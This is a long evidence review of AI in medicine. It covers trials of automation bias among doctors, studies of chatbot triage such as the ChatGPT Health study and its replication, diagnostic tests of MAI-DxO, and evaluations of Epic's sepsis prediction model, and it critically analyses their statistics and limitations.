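A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

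Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with the flawed version 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The two groups named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on average in the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

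The trial showed that letting doctors choose whether to consult the AI was not enough to protect them from flawed advice. It had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Rejecting advice that was right

Clinicians also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that AI predictions did not uniformly improve radiologists' diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own judgement. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

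Later trials with language models have mostly followed this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have prompted it badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two further trials, in which AI improved doctors' scores but doctors using it still did not reliably outscore the AI alone.

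*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in the same people. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which only the doctor or only the model was right at first.

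| Starting point | Doctor ended with the right answer | Doctor ended with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right (171 decisions) | 110 | 61 |
| Doctor right, model wrong (48 decisions) | 31 | 17 |

The doctors made the better choice about 64% of the time in either situation. But the model was right far more often than it was wrong, so they lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and only 17 by accepting bad advice. These counts imply that the model was 87.5% accurate, so a doctor who copied all its answers would have scored higher than the average doctor who considered them.

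These experiments are a serious argument against assuming that human review makes a model safer. They apply less well to examination by a human, because the doctors had no patient in front of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists the patient's clinical history improved their diagnoses.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Developers often propose that models explain their answers so that clinicians can spot mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gain was 5.0 points for those who saw only a diagnosis and 2.5 points for those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, but both of these gains could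 have been due to chance.

Seeing the model's reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at catching its errors than seeing a bare diagnosis did, and seeing the ranked list made them much worse. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases if they saw its reasoning and 30.6% if they saw only the diagnosis. With the ranked list, they followed its top answer in 80.0% of cases.

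Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned this way and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The benefit persisted when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct. It disappeared when they included only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases in which format could matter.

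Citations had a similar double effect in the dermatology experiment. When doctors thought a source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt correct advice (76.9% against 34.0%). But when the model's answer was wrong, only 8 of 23 kept their own correct answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign this impression of support, so some answers may have been more plausible than others.

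Showing clinicians the model's confidence should help if they pay attention to it. All six carcinomas that both the model and a pathologist missed had low confidence scores, yet the less experienced pathologists still followed the model. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a similar approach. Seventy-two doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

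This is the best evidence for any remedy here, but the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

Another proposal is to have clinicians record their own view before they see the model's. The dermatologists did this and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after seeing wrong advice. The thyroid examiners did too, and most of their changes were for the worse. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* describes, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and clinicians did better with either than with conventional resources. Recording a view first at least leaves evidence of whether the clinician changed it.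 The hospital records described earlier lack that evidence.

Training has also not been shown to protect clinicians from wrong advice. All of the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the AI's errors still lowered their scores. The course may have prevented a larger drop, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. Clinical experience gave partial protection in the mammogram experiment and apparently full protection against false aneurysm alarms, but hospitals cannot quickly give new doctors that experience.

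### From experiments to practice

Experimenters make errors common to study them in a short session. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong, and half of one group's cases in the Pakistani trial contained errors. Clinicians who see that many mistakes may become suspicious. When errors are rare, clinicians may check less carefully, but there will also be fewer errors to miss. An experiment with a high error rate cannot show which effect is larger.

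*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on a more accurate model, which was wrong in only 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with its help. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of those 120 cases. Most of these matches may not reflect deference, because in 81 of them the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI. They switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one only 12 times, and from a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times.

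However, the pathologists were not especially good at resisting bad advice. They were right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so they gave up a correct diagnosis in at least three out of 10 of those 39. This is close to the rate among the dermatologists (17 of 48). Little harm occurred because the model was seldom wrong. At a hospital with different scanners or patients, the same pathologists could be working with a much less accurate model.

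In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells on slides, with and without time pressure. They abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, and made the opposite change in 29. Time pressure did not alter the rate of harmful changes, about 7%, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Participants in an experiment also know that their mistakes won't harm patients, which could make them careless or more willing to disagree with a model that their hospital would expect them to follow.

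There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers could not distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had not received an assessment, which is evidence against wholesale copying. This result does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

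Experiments that last an afternoon also cannot detect a gradual loss of skill. Sánchez found one study of this, from four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The study covered only colonoscopies done without the AI. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. But if the doctors had come to rely on the AI, a patient who asked for an examination without it would get a less practised examiner than before.

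## Tests of AI triage on written cases and with members of the public

A patient who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital usually has no clinician to correct a wrong answer. The chatbot also depends entirely on what the patient types, unlike the triage tools nurses use. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. A Florida man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a blood clot in the lung.

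### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of the tool's safety.

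The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians decided how urgent each of the 60 vignettes was, using four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

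The researchers then presented each vignette in 16 forms, for a total of 960 responses. The forms varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone close to the patient played down the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
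|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The 51.6% in the last row (33 of 64 responses) became the study's best-known result. It comes from only four vignettes about two patients. One patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and accounts for 5 of the 33 errors. The other 28 errors concern a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is building up, which under asthma guidelines means breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often on the grounds that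 the patient could still speak in full sentences.

After reviewers raised concerns, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining both sets gives an under-triage rate of 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% estimates how often real users with emergencies get bad advice, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. One reviewer objected in the published peer review file that most of the 16 variations barely affected the answers, so the study had not really tested the software 960 times.

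The remark by a companion had the clearest effect of the four details, but only in vignettes with two acceptable answers. There, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the companion played the symptoms down and in 8 of 240 when nobody did, so shifts were four times as common with the remark. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, and does not mean that shifts were 11.7 times as common. Few of the shifts can have been dangerous, because only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes were less urgent than the physicians had accepted. In the clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112 responses) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that could be chance. The study is good evidence that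 a companion can sway the advice in borderline cases, but not that this leads to missed emergencies.

Race and gender had no significant effect, though the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a large one.

Among patients who could safely stay at home, including measurements in the prompt cut over-triage from 95.3% to 34.4%. But all five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when the prompt included laboratory results, and ChatGPT Health made none when it had only the symptoms. In several of the wrong answers, it cited stable vital signs or normal kidney function as reassuring. This weakens the argument Ramaswamy and colleagues made to reviewers that their error rates are probably a lower bound because real users supply less complete information.

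The study also tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed its suicide crisis line message. For a patient who had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 responses without measurements and in none of the 16 with them. The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", according to Mount Sinai. The counts look more erratic than inverted. The message appeared in 16 of 96 responses for the three scenarios in the highest risk group and in 25 of 128 for the other four.

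### The replication

The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these instructions affected the results. They gave the 60 vignettes, each in one basic form, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original prompt and a version rewritten as an ordinary patient's message, which the models could answer freely. Two language models then assigned each free answer to one of the four levels.

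On the four emergency vignettes, the six models under-triaged in 17% of responses to the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer. The rate was 50% when the question used the patient's wording and the models answered in free text. It was 21% when the researchers kept that wording but again required a single letter, so the difference between the last two rates came from the form of the answer.

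Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage still advised the patient to be seen the same day. The models typically told the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The scale has no level for such advice, and the language models that scored it put it under "24 to 48 hours". One physician who reviewed a small sample of free-text answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

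These results undermine any general claim that AI chatbots miss half of emergencies. They don't rule out that problem in ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because it was unavailable in their region. The table shows how often each system advised going to the emergency department immediately. Where a cell gives two numbers, the two scoring models produced different figures.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, free text |
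|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |

ChatGPT Health's worst result is in the first row. Under the same restrictive prompt, the other models always sent the asthma patient whose case included measurements to the emergency department, so the prompt alone cannot explain why ChatGPT Health rarely did, though it may have contributed. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. ChatGPT Health might or might not have improved in free text as GPT-5.2 did.

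Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the fair comparison for their 17% is ChatGPT Health's result on the basic form of the four vignettes, where it made one error in the four cases. That comparison is generous to ChatGPT Health, because the basic form was the only one of the 16 forms in which it recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient without measurements.

The models produced a new response for each format, so the replication also cannot show that free-text answers contain the same advice as letter answers and only score worse. Even when the advice is sound, its safety depends on what the patient does next. In 60% of free-text answers, the decision to seek more urgent care depended on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading. A patient at home may neither take the reading nor wait for the answer, though a nurse could do either.

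### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric triage relies less on measurements and more on what people report. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Two authors work for Microsoft, which makes a health chatbot.

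The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence. They often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but chose the lower level because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. Among cases that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

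Over-triage accounted for 763 of the 786 errors. For patients who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the four levels. Some of these cases may have had no clear answer, since pairs of clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63.1% of the time, and less often at the middle levels. But the chatbots still did worst at this level when the researchers used only cases on which clinicians had reached a consensus.

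The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. This is the trade-off described earlier for mammogram software, except that chatbot users cannot see the threshold.

ChatGPT Health showed a different pattern, performing best in the middle of the scale. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test in which OpenEvidence, another medical AI product, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. Results vary so much between products that the rate for one is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

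The psychiatric test probably made the chatbots' task easier than it would be in practice. A language model wrote each message to include every fact needed for the decision, and the median message was 564 words long. Someone in a crisis may send one line, or may write about a plan or a persecutor without mentioning their mental health.

### Why accuracy falls when people use the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models with ordinary people describing the medical problem. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Participants read scenarios about everyday health problems, then chose one of five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they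 had considered.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants without a language model chose the level of care about as well as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition.

The transcripts show that when participants described the problem themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on a minor term in the user's message.

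Small differences in wording could change the advice. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was told to go to hospital, while the other wrote of a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a dark room.

The rest of the loss occurred after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A doctor questions the patient to find out which symptoms matter, then usually recommends one course of action, but these participants had to do much of both themselves.

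Using a language model to play the patients, instead of human participants, hid much of the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3%. A developer who relied on this kind of test would overestimate how well the product works with people.

The study is limited because its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024. A co-author writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain. That is only partly convincing, because the tests of newer models described above had no human users. A model that asked better questions could recover much of the missing information, and in the replication 37% of free-text answers already asked the patient a question.

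Some of the missing information may depend on whether patients expect a chatbot or a doctor to read their reports. *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms for one or the other. The reports for the chatbot were shorter (229 characters against 256) and less useful for judging urgency, including among participants who had the symptoms. Patients who expect a human reader may therefore provide more useful information, even before any examination.

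### Following real patients

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, followed 1,470 people who were seeking care for themselves. The study took place at CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, which had added a symptom assessment by the company Ada Health to its app. Some of the authors worked for Ada. Before the assessment, and again after reading its report, participants stated what care they planned to seek. The researchers then used health records and an email survey to find out what they actually did.

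Three senior physicians judged what level of care each visit had required, without knowing what the software had advised. Among 382 participants with enough information, 29.8% had planned appropriate care before using the app and 64.4% went on to receive it. Much of the change came from people who had intended to see a specialist but saw a primary care doctor instead.

This is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it the assessment caused. Immediately after reading the report, only 35.3% of participants had an appropriate plan, up from 30.0% in the same group. Most of the improvement came later, after the app offered ways to book a consultation. Participants may have followed the advice, or taken the first suitable appointment on the screen. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many would have got appropriate care without the assessment.

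The evidence on false reassurance is even more limited. Of the 96 participants who had planned to visit an emergency department, 38.5% chose less urgent care after the assessment. The physicians could rate 29 such decisions and approved of 27. With a sample this small, the true share of safe decisions could be as low as 78%. The app had also told people not to use it in an emergency.

The researchers could not find out what 749 of the 1,470 participants did. They knew that another 50 had managed their symptoms at home, but without clinical notes they could not judge whether this was wise. A patient whom the app had wrongly persuaded to stay at home would most likely be in one of these two groups. The study therefore provides evidence that an app can direct people to a more suitable doctor, but very little about people the app may have kept from seeing a doctor at all.

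### Diagnosing a case that someone else has prepared

The most impressive results for AI come from tests of diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that challenge one another's conclusions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test and an earlier version of the system. The system receives a short summary of a case and must request any further information from a separate "gatekeeper" model, which has the case file. The test scores the final diagnosis and adds up the cost of the consultations and investigations.

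In results published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through two sets of cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, had criticised the earlier comparison because the physicians could not use textbooks or other resources. The new study partly addressed this by letting physicians consult reference materials. This helped on the hard cases, where physicians without the materials scored only 22%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), but it closed only a small part of the gap between physicians and the AI.

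Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients from records of real emergency visits to a Boston hospital, using the information available at three points between triage and admission.

These results most strongly support the argument that superior accuracy justifies replacing doctors, but Microsoft's test does not measure whether a system can decide whom to examine. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the emergency cases all came from admitted patients with a final diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 people with headaches contact a clinic, and five of them have a bleed in the brain. A test built from hospital admissions might include those five and almost none of the others. A system could diagnose all five correctly after a scan, but the hospital would still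 not know whether the system would have sent them for the scan, or how many of the other 995 it would also have sent.

The case files also contain the results of examinations. If MAI-DxO asks whether the patient's neck is stiff, the gatekeeper can answer because a doctor checked. If the file has no answer, the gatekeeper may invent a plausible one. The test shows that the system is good at choosing and interpreting findings, which makes it a strong candidate for use in human review of files. But the test cannot show that a patient could safely go without the examination that produced those findings.

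A model can also identify the right condition but misjudge how urgent it is. In one response, ChatGPT Health identified probable ketoacidosis but still advised waiting up to 48 hours. The models that Bean and colleagues tested were far better at naming a condition than at choosing the right level of care, even when tested without human users.

Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases in Microsoft's test corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. Such errors could raise or lower either side's score, but they are unlikely to explain a lead of more than 30 percentage points.

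Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians. The study would test whether the system can get the information it needs from a person instead of a file. To test triage, the researchers would also need to include patients who turn out to be well and follow up everyone the system reassured.

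## Risk scores in hospitals, measured against outcomes

Hospitals have used some risk scores for years, so researchers can compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and is a leading cause of death in hospital. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but doctors often cannot tell whether a patient is developing sepsis.

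### The first version of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' electronic medical records cover 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 the company released a model that uses data in the record to give each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, recalculated every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

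Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when it was first externally validated, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The study covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of them. The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, about 88% of which did not involve sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported.

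The negative predictive value was 95%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But 93% of stays did not involve sepsis anyway, so nurses could learn very little from the absence of an alert.

The model was most useful for the 183 patients it flagged who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all patients with sepsis, and one in 38 hospital stays with an alert involved such a patient.

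Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms for ward doctors and nurses, but it would also have missed at least as many cases as the 1,709 missed at the study's threshold of 6. The hospital's own committee had chosen that threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This is a better argument, though it assumes that staff would still respond promptly after dozens of alerts that had not helped anyone.

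### Alerts that follow a doctor's suspicion

A sepsis alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how often this happened in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They looked for the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, this sign came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

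| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. One reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics, the score could rise, and a study that used the later score would count it as a prediction. An earlier evaluation described by EHRIntelligence also found that, at the model's more accurate thresholds, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score was high enough for an alert.

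Part of the drop in accuracy may instead occur because the record contains less data early in a stay. A blood culture order also doesn't prove that a doctor had recognised sepsis. But if some of a score's accuracy comes from clinicians' orders, a hospital that reduced examinations because it had the score could make the score less accurate.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own patients. The table gives the results of three evaluations published in 2026: Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*; Dutta, McMurry and colleagues' *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*; and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues' *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic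 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. All the figures are for whole stays or visits and use versions of the same definition of sepsis.

| Study | Setting | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four US health systems, staff saw alerts | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, scores hidden | 0.89 | 82.4% | 11.4% |
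| Tuttle and colleagues | Three Tufts Medicine hospitals, scores hidden | 0.86 | 62.0% | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 visits and stays, and the new one did better at every site and every threshold. It also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted, its AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Among patients it flagged correctly, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. But at Mass General Brigham, excluding scores after the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

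These figures still overstate the model's performance, partly because Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. The model needs that count to work properly in the first hour. At the University of Michigan, the exclusion removed 30.1% of sepsis cases, so a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases corresponds to about 42% of all cases.

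The choice of patients also affects the AUC. In the Mass General Brigham study, 68.1% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. A model can get a high AUC by scoring a sprained wrist lower than pneumonia, a distinction doctors can make without its help. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Tuttle and colleagues identified a further problem with the usual way of evaluating such models, which is to take the highest score from each stay and check it against whether the patient developed sepsis. A doctor who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. When Tuttle's team tested the model hour by hour on this, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Tufts used the generic version of the model,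 and one trained on its own patients would probably have done better. The two other studies found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86, measured hourly or similarly, for predictions 4 to 12 hours ahead.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts so that staff don't tire of them. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing the model for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But in a simulation at Tufts, the same rule cut the hourly AUC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which silences the alert they need later.

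Results from one hospital are also a poor guide to results at another. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems would have needed a threshold of 14 and another 37. The first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

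### When an alert changes the outcome

A risk score in live use can alter the outcome researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. If the patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, researchers using this definition would then count the patient as having sepsis and the alert as correct.

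Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 are developing sepsis. If the alerts lead doctors to test and treat 10 others whose organs are failing for other reasons, the model will appear to be right about 30 patients. If instead early treatment prevents organ failure in 5 of the 20, the model will appear to be right about only 15, although those 5 are the patients it helped most.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they think the effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and all four health systems were already using alerts from the old one. Hiding the scores from staff, as Tufts and Mass General Brigham did, avoids the problem but can't show how staff would have responded. No method that relies on treatment records can count patients who had sepsis but were never treated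 for it, the people a missed alert harms most.

A randomised trial can test whether alerts help, provided the outcome does not depend on the diagnosis. Tarabichi and colleagues published one in 2022, with 598 patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland. For half the patients, doctors could see a sepsis flag, which also notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, and the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score. But it shows that an alert can be useful even if most alerts are false. None of the three 2026 evaluations measured whether the new version saves lives.

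### AI-informed triage in three emergency departments

Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of the triage software described at the start of this report. The researchers compared visits to three emergency departments in the six months before and the six months after each adopted the software, about 175,000 visits in total. Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each recommended level before entering their own.

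After the change, nurses more often identified patients who went on to need intensive care or die in hospital. The sickest patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and in a later paper on the same departments, Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the software, after adjusting for other changes.

As in any before-and-after comparison, other changes could explain some of this. The departments introduced the software between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still affecting who came to hospital. They also handled 7,840 more visits in the later period. Visits at levels 4 and 5 increased by 12,366, while visits at levels 1 and 2 barely changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after). If all the extra visits were for minor problems, they would explain almost two-thirds of the increase at levels 4 and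 5 without any change in how nurses rated patients. Levin and colleagues think that faster care made room for the extra visits, which is plausible but hard to prove without comparing departments that did not adopt the software. The three sites introduced it at different times, which makes it a little less likely that a single event explains the change at all of them.

Some patients may have been worse off. Chest pain became more common among patients whom nurses rated less urgent. In many of these patients the cause was probably harmless, and moving them to a faster queue would have been right. But the study did not follow people after they left the emergency department, so it cannot show whether any of them had a heart attack at home.

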